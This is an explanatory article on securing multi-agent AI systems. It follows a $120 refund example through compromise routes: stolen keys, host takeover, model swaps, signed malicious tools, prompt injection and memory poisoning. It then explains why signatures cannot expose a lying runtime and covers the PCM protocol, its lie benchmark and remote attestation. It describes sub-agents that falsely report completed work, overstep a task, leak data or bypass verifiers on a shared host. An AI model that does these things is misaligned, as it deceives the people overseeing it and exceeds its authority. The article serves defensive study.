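# Detecting compromised AI agent runtimes and limiting what a compromised sub-agent can do

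## What an agent runtime is and how it can be compromised

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a database query, a web search or a call to a payment system. The agent works in a loop in which the model plans a step, the surrounding software performs it, and the result goes back to the model as input for the next step. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an Australian government-funded study, uses this loop to distinguish an agent from a single prompt or a fixed workflow.

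Agents also pass work to one another. The agent that hands out part of a task is the orchestrator, and the agent that receives it is a sub-agent. Coding assistants already start several sub-agents to work on parts of a problem in parallel. The practice is newer elsewhere. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they had not yet seen one that deliberately connected different agents across several business functions.

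When a sub-agent finishes, it returns a message, a record, an access token or a software package to the orchestrator, often with a digital signature. The signature shows which key signed the item and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show whether the software that used the key was working properly, so anyone who builds or assesses such a system needs another way to check. They also need to limit the harm a sub-agent can do if it goes wrong.

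For example, a shop might use an orchestrator to handle customer complaints. A customer asks for a refund on order 81. A staff member approves a refund of up to $200, and the approval lasts one hour. The orchestrator then gives a sub-agent the single job of refunding $120 on order 81. The sub-agent reads the order and the customer's message, calls the payment system, and returns a signed message stating that the refund went through.

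### The layers of a runtime

The runtime is everything that executes an agent, from the model down to the machine.

| Layer | What it does | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces text, including proposed tool calls | Proposes a refund of $120 on order 81 |
| Prompt and other context | Supplies everything the model reads before it answers | The job, the order record, the customer's message |
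| Agent code | Assembles the context, passes the model's proposals to tools and returns the results | The program that turns the proposal into a payment request |
| Tools | Perform actions when the agent calls them | Order lookup and payment |
| Memory | Keeps information between steps or sessions | Notes on earlier complaints |
| Libraries, operating system and host | Run the code and hold its files and credentials | The server, with the signing key and the payment credential on it |

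Researchers often call the software around the model the "harness". Some reserve that word for the part that runs the loop and use "scaffold" for what developers assemble beforehand, such as the system prompt, the tool definitions and the list of available sub-agents. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) rejects the split because the harness keeps rebuilding and extending the scaffold's contents while the agent runs. The prompt and tools that a security inspector approves at launch may therefore be different a few steps later.

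Many of an agent runtime's weaknesses are in the code outside the model, and a better model would not fix that code. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of agent source code, sorts these weaknesses into five groups: untrusted text that enters prompts or memory, unsafe conversion of model output into file paths and shell commands, poor isolation of tools from each other and from the host, unsafe network requests, and missing authorisation checks.

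### Keys, signatures and the two protocols

A hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a hash. With a good hash function, finding two different inputs with the same hash is computationally infeasible, so matching hashes are strong evidence that two files are identical.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys, which are numbers that control a cryptographic calculation. The owner signs with the private key, which is kept secret, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. In most schemes the signer hashes the message and signs the hash, and the verifier repeats the hash calculation, so changing even one character makes the check fail. A certificate, signed by a trusted body called a certification authority, ties a public key to a named owner. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) points out that without this tie, anyone with a key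 pair could sign a message and attribute it to the President of the United States. The US federal standard also warns that a product can conform to it and still leave the overall system insecure.

Two protocols carry most of the relevant traffic. One of them, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), connects an agent to its tools. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent standards. Under the MCP specification, a program called a server offers tools, which are functions the model can execute, and the application containing the model connects to that server. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project counts nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. In the refund example, an MCP server would offer the payment function.

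The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, connects agents to each other. The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* gives an example similar to the refund, in which a customer-service agent delegates a billing inquiry to a specialised billing agent. Each agent publishes an "agent card", a file that describes what it can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. The caller sends a task, the two agents exchange messages, and the other agent returns the finished work as an "artifact". The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the protocol treats the other agent as opaque, so the caller sees that agent's card and the progress of the task, but not its model, memory, tools or plan. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) write in *Who Governs the Machine?* that organisations rarely verify the trust relationships in such chains of agents cryptographically.

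### Five kinds of compromise

In a compromised runtime, an attacker or a fault controls what the agent does or reports. This can happen in at least five ways. Each leaves different parts of the runtime untouched, and this determines which checks could detect the compromise.

If an attacker copies the sub-agent's private key, perhaps from a carelessly stored backup, a second program elsewhere can sign messages as the sub-agent. The sub-agent's model, code, tools and host are unchanged, and it keeps making correct refunds, so inspecting it may reveal nothing wrong. NIST makes the security of the whole scheme depend on the secrecy of the private key because the verifier's calculation gives the same result whether the thief or the owner signed the message.

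An attacker who controls the machine can use the agent's signing key without stealing it, by altering the agent code or the operating system and letting the altered program sign as usual. The key, the certificate and the agent's name stay the same, and the model may too. *Beyond the Agent Harness* (2026), a case study of an automated software-production system, shows how this kind of access can defeat other safeguards. In drills, the system's verifier rejected forged, outdated and tampered receipts as designed. But its checks ran on the same virtual machine and under the same system user as the publishing step, and the scheduler held an administrator's token. The study acknowledges that an adversary with that access could bypass the verifier. The main answer to this kind of compromise is remote attestation, a signed report of what software a machine has loaded, usually rooted in the machine's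 hardware.

Someone can replace an agent's model without changing any program files by redirecting its requests to a different model, which may be cheaper, older or deliberately trained to misbehave. The prompt, tools, host and signing key stay the same. In systems with several models, the harness already chooses which one receives each request (*From Question Answering to Task Completion*, 2026), so changing a routing setting could be enough. An orchestrator that reaches the sub-agent through A2A would have no direct way to see the switch. Good results would not rule out a switch either. *SoK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks on agents, cites earlier experiments in which backdoored agent back ends performed normal tasks well and misbehaved only in particular circumstances.

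Malicious code can also arrive inside a tool or update that its publisher has properly signed. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for MCP tools, in which the publisher signs one exact version of the package, and the application that uses it stores the publisher's public key and checks every later release against it. If a release contains a hidden routine or pulls in a compromised version of another package, the signature covers that too, so the release still passes the check. An application typically starts a local MCP server once and keeps it running for the whole session, so malicious code in that process can read the inputs of every call to the server's tools. Common package managers also allow code to run during installation, as Yang and colleagues note, so a malicious package may do damage before the agent first uses the tool.

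Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. It works because the model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. The customer's message about order 81 might contain an instruction to send the money to a different account. If the model complies, the attacker has gained control of the sub-agent by changing only its context. The model's weights, the agent code, the tools, the host and the key are still exactly what the shop installed, and every file still matches its approved hash. *SafeHarness* (2026), a proposed defence for agents, assumes such an attacker, who may compromise any outside channel but cannot modify the model's weights or the harness code.

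An injection can outlast its session because agents that write to long-term memory may store the planted text and retrieve it weeks later. Yang and colleagues describe an attack that plants such records through ordinary queries, without access to the memory store.

The sub-agent can also go wrong without being attacked. It might notice that the same customer's order 80 also arrived late and refund that as well. Reid and colleagues trace failures like this to the gap between what a person meant by an instruction and how the agent interpreted it while running. Conventional programs have bugs too, but explicit code limits most of what they can do. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) argues that language-model agents can take a much wider and less predictable range of actions, occasionally including unsafe tool use. Whether an attacker was involved matters a great deal to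 an investigator but hardly affects containment, because the payment system receives the same unauthorised request in both cases and can refuse it by the same rule.

### What a compromised sub-agent could do

The simplest harm is a false report. The sub-agent could return a signed message that the refund went through when it did not, or report a failure so that the orchestrator pays a second time.

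It could also misuse permissions it really holds. The job was for $120 and the approval was for up to $200, so a sub-agent that received the full approval could pay out another $80 without exceeding any stated limit. If the approval is not restricted to order 81, or not restricted to a single payment, the possible loss grows with every request the sub-agent can send within the hour. In a related failure, which security engineers call a "confused deputy", a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who should not have that authority. *Agentao* (2026), a design for a governed agent runtime, lists the confused deputy among its representative threats.

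A compromised sub-agent needs even less authority to leak data. Its job requires it to read the order record, and perhaps the customer's address and payment details. It could send this data out in a web request or hide it in the text of an otherwise normal tool call.

Finally, it could affect other agents, because other models read what it writes. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested this with an agent that had a shell, file access and an outgoing channel, and whose memory returned a policy that had already been revoked. In 62 runs, the agent acted unsafely on that policy and recorded its decision in a journal. A second agent, asked an ordinary operational question, repeated the dangerous action in 42 of those runs (67.7%), although it had never retrieved the revoked policy. Filtering what the second agent read cut this to 13 of 62. The experiment used an outdated rule rather than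 a hostile message, so these figures do not give a success rate for deliberate attacks. They do show that an agent's own notes can pass a bad decision to another agent without any further tampering.

The defender therefore has to detect that a sub-agent is compromised and limit what it can do. Those limits should not depend entirely on detection. An alarm that cuts off access is useful, but several of the compromises described above produce little evidence for it to detect. An attacker can use a stolen key without altering the real sub-agent, prompt injection leaves the sub-agent's files unchanged, and an altered host can falsify the records that a monitor on the same machine relies on.

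Even successful detection takes time. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) tested AEGIS, a monitoring system for agents on high-performance computers, against four attacks, with three trials of each. AEGIS detected all of them, with a median delay of about half a second. It can then slow the agent down, cut its access to shared files, suspend it, or end the job and revoke its credentials. The result is good, though the test was small, but half a second is still long enough for an agent to send a payment request or to leak a customer's address, which can't be taken back once sent.

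The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from security agencies in five countries, advises organisations to anticipate what could go wrong. For the refund, this means setting the limits before the sub-agent starts work. A payment system that accepts only one refund, on order 81 and for at most $120, will reject a larger or second one even if nobody has noticed that the sub-agent is compromised.

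## Why a valid signature does not show that the signer is sound

A payment limit caps what a compromised sub-agent can spend, but it doesn't help the orchestrator decide whether to believe the sub-agent's reply. In the refund example, the reply is a signed statement that $120 went to the customer for order 81. The signature check would pass whether or not any money had moved, and the orchestrator closes the complaint if it believes the statement.

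### The argument

A signature verifier takes an artifact, a signature and a public key, and returns "valid" or "invalid". With a secure scheme, "valid" means that someone used the matching private key to sign exactly these bytes. Anyone without that key has only a negligible chance of forging a signature that passes.

Suppose two runtimes can both use the sub-agent's private key. In the first, the sub-agent calls the payment system, the refund goes through, and the runtime signs the sentence "Refund of $120 on order 81 completed". In the second, an attacker controls the agent code, no refund takes place, and the runtime signs the same sentence. The message and the public key are the same in both cases. If the runtimes use Ed25519, a common scheme that adds no randomness when signing, the signatures are also identical. Other schemes mix a fresh random number into each signature, but a compromised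 runtime can draw that number exactly as a sound one does, so differences between the signatures don't show which runtime is compromised.

The verifier therefore receives the same inputs in both cases, so it has to return the same answer. A longer key or better verification code would not change this, because the information that distinguishes the two cases never reaches the verifier.

The argument can also be put in terms of probability. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the sub-agent is compromised change like this when a valid signature arrives:

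odds after = odds before × P(valid signature | compromised) ÷ P(valid signature | sound)

A sound runtime and a compromised one both produce a valid signature every time, so a valid signature doesn't change the odds that the runtime is compromised. If the orchestrator starts with odds of 1 to 999, those odds are the same after a thousand valid signatures. A valid signature is, however, strong evidence that a message didn't come from an outsider without the key, who would almost never produce one.

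The content of a message can still reveal a compromised runtime. For example, a report of a $500 refund should raise an alarm if the job was to refund $120. But an attacker who wants to stay hidden will send only what a sound sub-agent might have sent. Prompt injection makes this easy, since the model writes the false message in its usual style. Rhodes and Kang (2026) argue in *Proof of Execution* that text can corrupt a model's behaviour without any observable change to the planning component. They conclude that containment must happen lower down, where proposed actions turn into lasting effects.

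More signatures from the same key don't help either. A receiver can check that a reply is recent by asking the sub-agent to sign a previously unused number, but a compromised runtime can sign that number too. Linking log entries has a similar weakness. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026), a working document submitted to the internet's main standards body, proposes an action log in which the agent signs each entry and includes a hash of the previous one. The chain breaks if someone later deletes or inserts an entry, but it stays consistent if the agent writes a false entry at the time. Nelson also acknowledges that a compromised runtime could ask the verifier for permission, receive "allowed", and then ignore the limits that came with it.

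### What would break the argument

The argument fails if the verifier receives an input that the compromised runtime cannot produce and that depends on the fact in question. The sub-agent's certificate meets only the first condition. The sub-agent can't forge the certification authority's signature, but the authority issued the certificate months ago, and the certificate is the same before and after an attack. The payment system's own record of the refund meets both conditions, because the sub-agent can't write it and it exists only if the payment system processed the refund.

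Different facts require different evidence. Remote attestation can detect an altered program, but it would miss a prompt injection. A second signature from the orchestrator can show that it agreed to assign the job. The payment record shows whether the refund was made, but not whether the sub-agent also copied the customer's address.

### The same limit in software packages

Software distributors ran into this problem before agent builders did. In 2020, investigators found that attackers had broken into the build system of SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software. During the build, the attackers' malware replaced one source file with a version containing a back door. SolarWinds then signed the finished update with its genuine certificate, so the attackers didn't need to steal the signing key. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update.

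The attacker who put a back door in two 2024 releases of XZ Utils, a compression library that most Linux systems include, also signed those releases. Using the name Jia Tan, the attacker had worked on the library for more than two years and gained the right to publish releases. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the back door after noticing that remote logins took about half a second too long. Part of the malicious build script was in the released archive but missing from the public source repository. Checking the signature could not reveal this difference, but comparing the archive with the repository would have.

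Package registries have since adopted build provenance, a signed record in which the build service names the repository and process that produced a package. This hinders an attacker who steals a publishing password and uploads a package from a laptop, but it gives much less protection against an attacker who can influence the real build.

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages on the npm registry. All 84 carried valid provenance. *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*, by the security company CybelAngel, calls this the first documented case of this on npm. One of the packages had more than 12.7 million downloads a week.

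The attackers combined three weaknesses, according to Dr. Web's *42 TanStack-Pakete vergiftet*, a German article that draws on TanStack's own account of the incident:

1. An automated job in TanStack's repository ran code from changes that outsiders had proposed.
2. The job shared a cache with the project's main repository. The attackers proposed a change that planted malicious files in the cache, and the project's automation loaded them after a maintainer merged a later change.
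3. The attackers' code read short-lived identity tokens from the memory of the release process and used them to publish under TanStack's identity.

All 84 malicious package versions went out within six minutes. Their provenance was accurate because they had come through TanStack's release process, so a customer who checked it would have confirmed where the packages came from but not learned that they were malicious.

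In a similar attack on 4 August, someone took over the GitHub account behind keyv, a caching library with about 127 million weekly downloads, and released poisoned versions through the project's real workflow, again with valid provenance. According to SC Media's commentary *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm*, the attack spread to more than 1,280 packages within hours. The malicious code looked for publishing tokens on build machines and used them to release infected versions of the victims' own packages. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported that ten malicious versions of a code generator appeared later that month, also with valid provenance.

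In September, an attacker targeted an MCP server called dforge-mcp. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* describes how the attacker, who had access to the source repository, changed its release workflow to publish any new code on the main branch straight to npm. The malicious release was the latest version for about 35 minutes. When someone started the server, hidden code in the release opened a remote shell on the machine. The release would have passed npm's own signature audit. CloudSEK, the security company that investigated, concluded that "Provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest". The provenance record did help afterwards, because it is still in a public log and identifies the attacker's exact change to the source.

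Sometimes a verifier has the information it needs to tell a legitimate signer from an impostor but doesn't check it. npm lets a maintainer name a GitHub repository that may publish a package, and until recently it identified that repository only by name. If the maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, a stranger could register the old name and publish new versions of the package. GitHub's identity token already contained permanent numeric IDs that would have distinguished the two repositories, but npm didn't check them. Researchers at Bloom Security carried out the attack on their own package and counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, according to Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026). GitHub has since shipped fixes, but nobody knows whether attackers used the flaw before then. Bloom also estimates that AI agents install close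 to 350 packages a month on a typical developer's machine, usually without anyone reviewing them.

### Letting someone else write the record

A provenance record comes from a build service rather than from the package's author. Messages between agents usually come with no such independent record. A2A and MCP define how to send a message, but neither gives the receiver a way to check the sender's account of what it did.

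*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) proposes a protocol, Proof-Carrying Messages, that would provide one. Each claim in a message comes with records that the sending agent could not have written. Ghosh's running example is also a $120 refund on order 81. One agent asks another to pay it, and claims that a person named Alice approved refunds of up to $200, that the refund software passed its tests, and that the agent fetched the order from a particular website. Without further evidence, the receiving agent has only the sender's word for these claims.

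In PCM, a separate service called the signer holds the signing keys, and the agent has none. The signer also keeps an append-only log. Before each tool call, the agent sends a request to the signer, which may allow the call, flag it, refuse it or refer it to a person. The signer logs its decision, along with the question and answer when a person has to respond.

The result of the call can reach the log in two ways. If the agent ran the tool itself, it reports the result, and the signer marks the record T1, meaning that the agent is the only source. If a separate program called an executor ran the tool, the executor reports the result over its own authenticated connection, and the signer marks the record T2. The signer chooses the mark based on which program is on the connection. An agent can't get a T2 mark by writing "T2" into its own report, because the receiver doesn't read the mark from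 that part of the record.

The log is a Merkle tree. The signer hashes each record, then hashes pairs of hashes together until one hash, the root, is left. It signs the root and the number of records. To prove that a record is in the log, the agent sends the record with the other hashes needed to calculate the root from it. For a log of *n* records, a proof needs at most log₂ *n* hashes, rounded up, which is four for nine records and 20 for a million. The receiver recalculates the root and compares it with the signed one. If anyone has altered the record, the two won't match.

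To send a message, the agent attaches the records it has selected and submits everything to the signer to be signed together. The signer adds the time and a one-time number, and signs only in that agent's name. The receiver, not the signer, checks whether the claims are true, and needs only the signer's public key and the message to do so.

### Proven, unproven and failed

The receiver gives each claim one of three results.

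| Result | When the receiver gives it | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Proven | The evidence is authentic, and a record that the agent did not write establishes the claim | The signer's records show that Alice approved this refund |
| Unproven | The evidence is missing, comes only from the agent, or shows less than the agent claims | The agent ran the refund tests itself and reported a pass |
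| Failed | The claim is malformed, the evidence is not authentic, or no record supports the claim | The executor's record shows that the tests failed |

The receiver rejects the whole message if any claim fails. If no claim fails but something is unproven, it returns "accept-unproven" and should treat the unproven part as only the sender's assertion. It returns a plain "accept" only if everything it requires is proven.

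The middle result, accept-unproven, keeps honest agents from being rejected just because they lack evidence. When Ghosh removed the evidence from 60 honest messages, PCM returned accept-unproven for all 60. But a dishonest agent can't always get this result by leaving out evidence. If an agent runs its tests with a command that reports success even when the tests fail, PCM treats a claim about that command as failed, with or without evidence, and even if an independent executor ran the command.

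Most of the difficulty is in connecting a genuine record to the right claim. Agents name their own tool calls, so an agent could name a request to read a file "refund-81-approved" and get Alice to approve it. An early draft of PCM would have accepted the record as proof that she had approved the refund. The current version requires three linked records: the signer's decision about the call, the question it put to Alice, and her answer. The agent can also ask the receiver to check that the approval covers the current request, because Alice may have approved a $5 refund when the message is for $50.

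PCM 0.1 supports only four kinds of claim: that tests passed, that a person approved something, that the agent reached a website, and that it wrote a particular file. It has no claim for a completed payment, so an orchestrator that uses it could verify Alice's approval but would still have to check the payment system to find out whether the customer got the money.

### The benchmark

To test the protocol, Ghosh built a set of 926 messages from real test runs, web requests, file writes and human approvals. Of these, 712 are lies in 16 classes, including invented events, real records that belong to another task, altered evidence, repeated messages and expired permissions. The labels are based on what happened during each run, independently of any verifier's output.

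PCM accepted 10 of the 712 lies, or 1.4% (95% confidence interval 0.8% to 2.6%). It rejected 626 and marked the other 76 as accept-unproven. It marked the claim as unproven in all 72 messages whose only evidence was the agent's own report.

Ghosh also modelled what receivers using six deployed protocols could check.

| Receiver | What it checks | Lies accepted, out of 712 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain A2A | Nothing in the message | 712 (100%) |
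| A2A with a signed agent card | The sender's card | 712 (100%) |
| uAgents | The sender's signature and the intended recipient | 702 (98.6%) |
| Signed web requests with replay checks | The sender's signature, the recipient, the age of the message and repeats | 682 (95.8%) |
| SCITT, a system of signed log receipts | Whether the cited records are in a trusted log | 550 (77.2%) |
| Mastercard Verifiable Intent | Signed authority for a purchase | 509 (71.5%) |
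| AP2, an agent payment protocol | Signed authority for a purchase | 504 (70.8%) |
| AP2, SCITT and signed web requests together | Everything that those three check | 365 (51.3%) |
| PCM | Each claim against records from someone other than the agent | 10 (1.4%) |

The protocols that only authenticate the sender do badly because the lying agent signs with its own valid key. SCITT catches 162 lies, all involving bad evidence, but it has no rule that connects a claim to a record, so an agent can cite a true record in support of a false claim. Combining three of the protocols still lets through about half of the lies and rejects 16 of the 83 honest messages.

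These comparisons somewhat favour PCM. AP2 and Verifiable Intent are designed to show that someone authorised a purchase, but 450 of the lies are about tests, websites and files, which neither protocol is meant to check. Ghosh also modelled all six rivals from their specifications instead of running their software, and added them after seeing the first results. However, some of the modelling choices favoured the rivals. AP2 rejected 63 lies only because the test messages lacked certain values, and counting those as accepted would raise the number it accepted from 504 to 567.

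A bigger reservation is that one person designed the protocol, the reference software and the benchmark, including the list of lies. In the first run, PCM accepted 23 of 687 lies. Ghosh then repaired the protocol and ran an enlarged set, so the figure of 10 in 712 partly measures PCM on problems Ghosh had already found and fixed. An outside attacker would try lies not on the list. Ghosh does report that PCM missed two of the four targets set in advance. It was meant to accept no lies and to prove at least 99% of honest claims, but it proved 97.4%. The code and the benchmark are public, so others can repeat the test with their own lies.

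The overhead is modest. A message with one claim has a median size of 4.2 to 6.1 kilobytes, roughly 7 to 13 times its size without proof. Checking takes about a millisecond, and the sender waits about a second for the signer to publish a root that covers its latest records.

### True records of things that have changed

The 10 lies that PCM accepted all relied on stale evidence. In five of them, a test suite passed, then someone changed the code and the suite failed, and the agent cited the earlier pass. In the other five, the agent wrote a file twice and cited the first version. Each record was authentic, but PCM can prove only that the recorded event happened, not that its result still holds.

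A receiver can reduce this risk by refusing old evidence. Ghosh recommends judging the age of a claim by its oldest record, since the agent could always add a newer one. If the receiver knows when the code last changed, it can refuse any earlier test result. For files, the receiver can eliminate the risk by hashing the file and comparing the result with the hash in the claim.

The agent also chooses which records to send and can leave out unfavorable ones, so PCM can't show that something did *not* happen. For a later version, Ghosh has designed a form of evidence that includes every record from the claimed event up to the moment of signing. This evidence takes up roughly one kilobyte per record.

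That would still miss anything that never entered the log. If the sub-agent has its own password for the payment system, it can send a refund without notifying the signer. Rhodes and Kang separate the component that plans an action from those that authorise it, carry it out and record it. Their guarantees hold only if every lasting effect appears in the record, which they treat as a central assumption. To make this likely, they give the credentials for changing anything only to the component that carries out approved actions, so a sub-agent has no payment password it could use to bypass the log.

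### Where the trust goes

With PCM, the receiver has to trust the signer instead of the agent. The indistinguishability argument also applies to the signer. A compromised signer can produce records of events that never happened, and those records will pass the receiver's check. PCM 0.1 uses a single key to sign the messages, the permissions and the log. Anyone who steals that key can sign messages as any agent on that log and forge approvals from Alice.

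Outside witnesses can limit part of the damage. A witness is a separate party that signs the log's root only if the log is consistent with what the witness saw before, so an attacker who rewrites earlier entries risks being caught. But witnesses don't sign messages or permissions, so they don't protect against forged ones.

The receiver must also trust the executor. PCM classifies an action by the name of the tool. If an executor recorded a successful web request under the name of a command-line tool, the receiver could take it as proof that tests had passed. The specification forbids this, but the receiver cannot check whether the executor complied.

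Moving trust from the agent to the signer is still worthwhile, because a signer is much smaller and simpler than an agent and gives an attacker less to target. It performs a few defined operations and doesn't have to follow instructions in customers' emails. The trusted computing base, the set of components that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold, no longer includes the model, its prompt, its planning code or the output of its tools.

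This advantage depends on keeping the signer out of the agent's reach. Ghosh suggests running it as a different user, on a different host or in a separate trust domain. The benchmark did not test that separation, because the signer and the executor ran in a single process. The verifier in *Beyond the Agent Harness* had no such separation from the publishing step it was supposed to check.

Even a perfect signer would not stop a compromised agent from misusing permissions it holds. The agent could request the full $200 and attach genuine proof of Alice's approval.

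### Signing outputs and delegations

Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, also take the signing key away from the agent, but for a different purpose. They want to help an investigator determine, after an incident, which company's system released a message and whether the company that supposedly delegated the task had agreed to it.

The software that hosts the agent hashes each message the agent outputs, then signs a record containing the hash, the time and the identity of the deployer (the organisation that runs the agent). The agent does not hold the key or fill in the signed fields. The record reveals any later change to the text, but not whether the text is true. If a prompt injection leads the agent to report a refund that never happened, the host signs the false report and the signature is valid.

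PCM's executor can contradict an agent's account of a test or a web request. Liu and Yu's host observes only the agent's output, so it has nothing to compare such an account with. They also assume that the host is sound and treat a compromised runtime as out of scope.

The delegation record adds an input that the sub-agent can't produce. Suppose the shop's orchestrator hands refunds to an outside company's payment agent, and an attacker who has stolen that company's key wants to make it look as though the shop ordered a refund on order 82. Liu and Yu compare three ways of recording who delegated to whom. In the first, a signed linked list, the outside company signs a record that includes a hash of the shop's earlier record. The second replaces that hash with the root of a Merkle tree over all the earlier records. The attacker can calculate either value from public data and sign a record containing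 it with the stolen key, so both designs accept the false delegation.

The remaining design requires both companies to sign the same description of the delegation, which includes a hash of the shop's record and every field of the new one. The attacker can't supply the shop's signature, so the verifier rejects the claim. Liu and Yu prove that breaking this would require forging a signature or finding a collision in the hash function. The design fails if the attacker has both companies' keys, and it doesn't cover delegations within a single company, where one key signs every step.

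In a live test with A2A, MCP and a small language model on one computer, the jointly signed version took an average of 813 milliseconds per task, compared with 771 without any evidence. All 30 tasks passed verification. In a separate test of the three designs, the verifier rejected all 27,000 deliberately damaged records, although Liu and Yu point out that this only shows that the software follows its own rules. Joint signing also requires the delegating company to be online to sign, and the delegation fails if it doesn't answer.

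### A checklist for signed claims

For each signed claim, anyone who builds or assesses an agent system should ask:

- **Who observed the event?** The best observer is the system in which the event happened, such as the payment system for a refund. An agent that describes its own work is a witness with a possible interest in the answer.
- **Who holds the key?** If the agent can sign anything it likes, the signature adds nothing to the agent's word. If a separate service holds the key, the next thing to check is whether the agent can reach that service's files, memory or administrator account.
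- **Could the agent have written the record?** A separate service may sign and store a record whose content came entirely from the agent, as PCM's signer does with T1 results.

These are the answers for the claims in this section:

| Signed claim | Who observed it | Who holds the key | Could the agent have written it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The refund went through", from the sub-agent | The sub-agent | The sub-agent or its host | Yes |
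| "The refund went through", from the payment system | The payment system | The payment system | No, unless it can use the payment system's key |
| "The tests passed", in a T1 record | The agent | PCM's signer | Yes, the signer only stored the agent's report |
| "The tests passed", in a T2 record | The executor | PCM's signer | No, but the result may be out of date |
| "Alice approved this refund" | PCM's signer, which received her answer | PCM's signer | No, if the signer is out of the agent's reach |
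| "Our agent released this text" | The host software | The host software | The model could not, but a compromised host could |
| "The shop delegated this task" | Both companies | Each company holds its own | No, unless an attacker has both keys |
| "This package came from this repository" | The build service | The build service or its signing provider | No, but whoever controls the source or the build decides what goes into the package |

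If the last column is "yes", the orchestrator should treat the claim as unconfirmed and check it against a system the agent does not control. For the refund, it can keep the complaint open until the payment system confirms that $120 went to the right customer.

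## Checking which software is running

The payment system can confirm a refund after the sub-agent makes it. Before handing over the job, the orchestrator has no similar record of whether the sub-agent is running the software the shop approved. Remote attestation can provide one as a signed report. The signing key is usually kept in hardware, where an attacker who controls only the agent's software cannot reach it.

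### The procedure

*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the roles in a common attestation architecture from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet's main standards body. The machine being checked, called the attester, sends evidence to a verifier. The verifier checks the evidence and passes its result to a relying party, which decides what the attester may do. In the refund example, the sub-agent's server is the attester, a separate service run by the shop is the verifier, and the orchestrator is the relying party.

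The verifier needs information from two other parties. The hardware maker vouches for the chip's signing key, and the software's supplier provides the approved hashes, which the IETF calls reference values. The check then goes as follows:

1. Each layer of the machine hashes the next layer before starting it. Code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader, the bootloader hashes the operating system kernel, and the kernel can hash the agent.
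2. The machine stores each hash, or measurement, where the software it describes can't change it.
3. The verifier sends a random number that it has never used before. The hardware signs the measurements together with this number.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the number, then compares the measurements with the approved values.
5. If everything matches, the relying party releases a key, some data or the job itself.

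The order in the first step matters because a malicious bootloader could record a false hash for the kernel. The machine records the bootloader's own hash before running it, so the verifier would still see that that hash is wrong.

Many machines store measurements in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with special registers. Software can't write a chosen value into these registers. It can only extend them:

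new register value = hash(old register value, hash of the component)

The final value therefore depends on every component and the order in which they loaded. An attacker who loads something extra can't remove it from the record without restarting the machine. But as Birkholz and colleagues point out, a TPM relies on another component to send it the measurements rather than inspecting anything itself. The check is only as good as the first layer, so designers make that layer hard to modify.

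The random number prevents an attacker from recording a good report and sending it again after changing the software. RFC 9334 also allows systems to show that a report is recent by using timestamps from synchronised clocks or a shared number that changes at intervals.

A fresh report can still come from the wrong machine, because a compromised sub-agent could forward the verifier's random number to an uncompromised machine and return that machine's report as its own. To guard against this, the attested program can create a new key pair and have the hardware include a hash of the public key in the report. If the shop encrypts the payment credential with that key, only the attested program can read it.

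The same technique can tie a result to a machine. In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) combined the hash of an agent's recorded outcome with the verifier's random number and included both in a TPM report. The test verifier accepted a good report. It flagged a report with a different model measurement, detected an old report sent in answer to a new number, and rejected a forged outcome attached to a genuine report. Sokolov used a software emulation of a TPM, and the model measurement was a placeholder rather than a hash of real weights. The test therefore shows that the protocol works but provides little evidence of how hard real hardware is to attack.

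### What to measure in an agent

Attestation for ordinary cloud software often covers only the program or its container, the package that holds the program and its libraries. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes one such system, SPIRE, which checks properties such as a running program's user account and the hash of its container image before issuing it a short-lived credential. This stops a rogue program on the same server from getting another program's credential just by requesting it. But Otsuka and colleagues conclude that all current authentication mechanisms cover the container and leave out the model weights, the system prompt and the intent behind the agent's next action.

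Those omissions matter more for an agent than for conventional software, because a new prompt can change what an agent does while all of its code stays the same. A fuller list of measurements would be:

| Component | What to hash | A change this could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Firmware and operating system, plus a separate report from the GPU | An operating system that falsifies the agent's records |
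| Agent code | The program and its libraries | A version that skips a check before paying |
| Model weights | The model files and any fine-tuned additions | A cheaper or backdoored model |
| System prompt | The exact text | Standing instructions to refund every request |
| Tools | The code and settings of each local tool | A payment tool that copies card details |
| Policy | The rules that limit the agent's actions | A rule that allows refunds on any order |

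The shop often can't check the model weights, because the sub-agent uses a model through an outside provider's service and the weights are on a machine the shop can't measure. In that case, attestation of the sub-agent's own server can show at most that the agent code is written to contact that provider over an authenticated connection.

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, tested how much the agent-specific checks add. They simulated agents at cooperating organisations and ran 14 kinds of attack against them, using five models and usually 75 trials per attack. Their system first checks the caller's credentials, then compares the agent's model, one of its tools and a hash of its system prompt with the approved versions.

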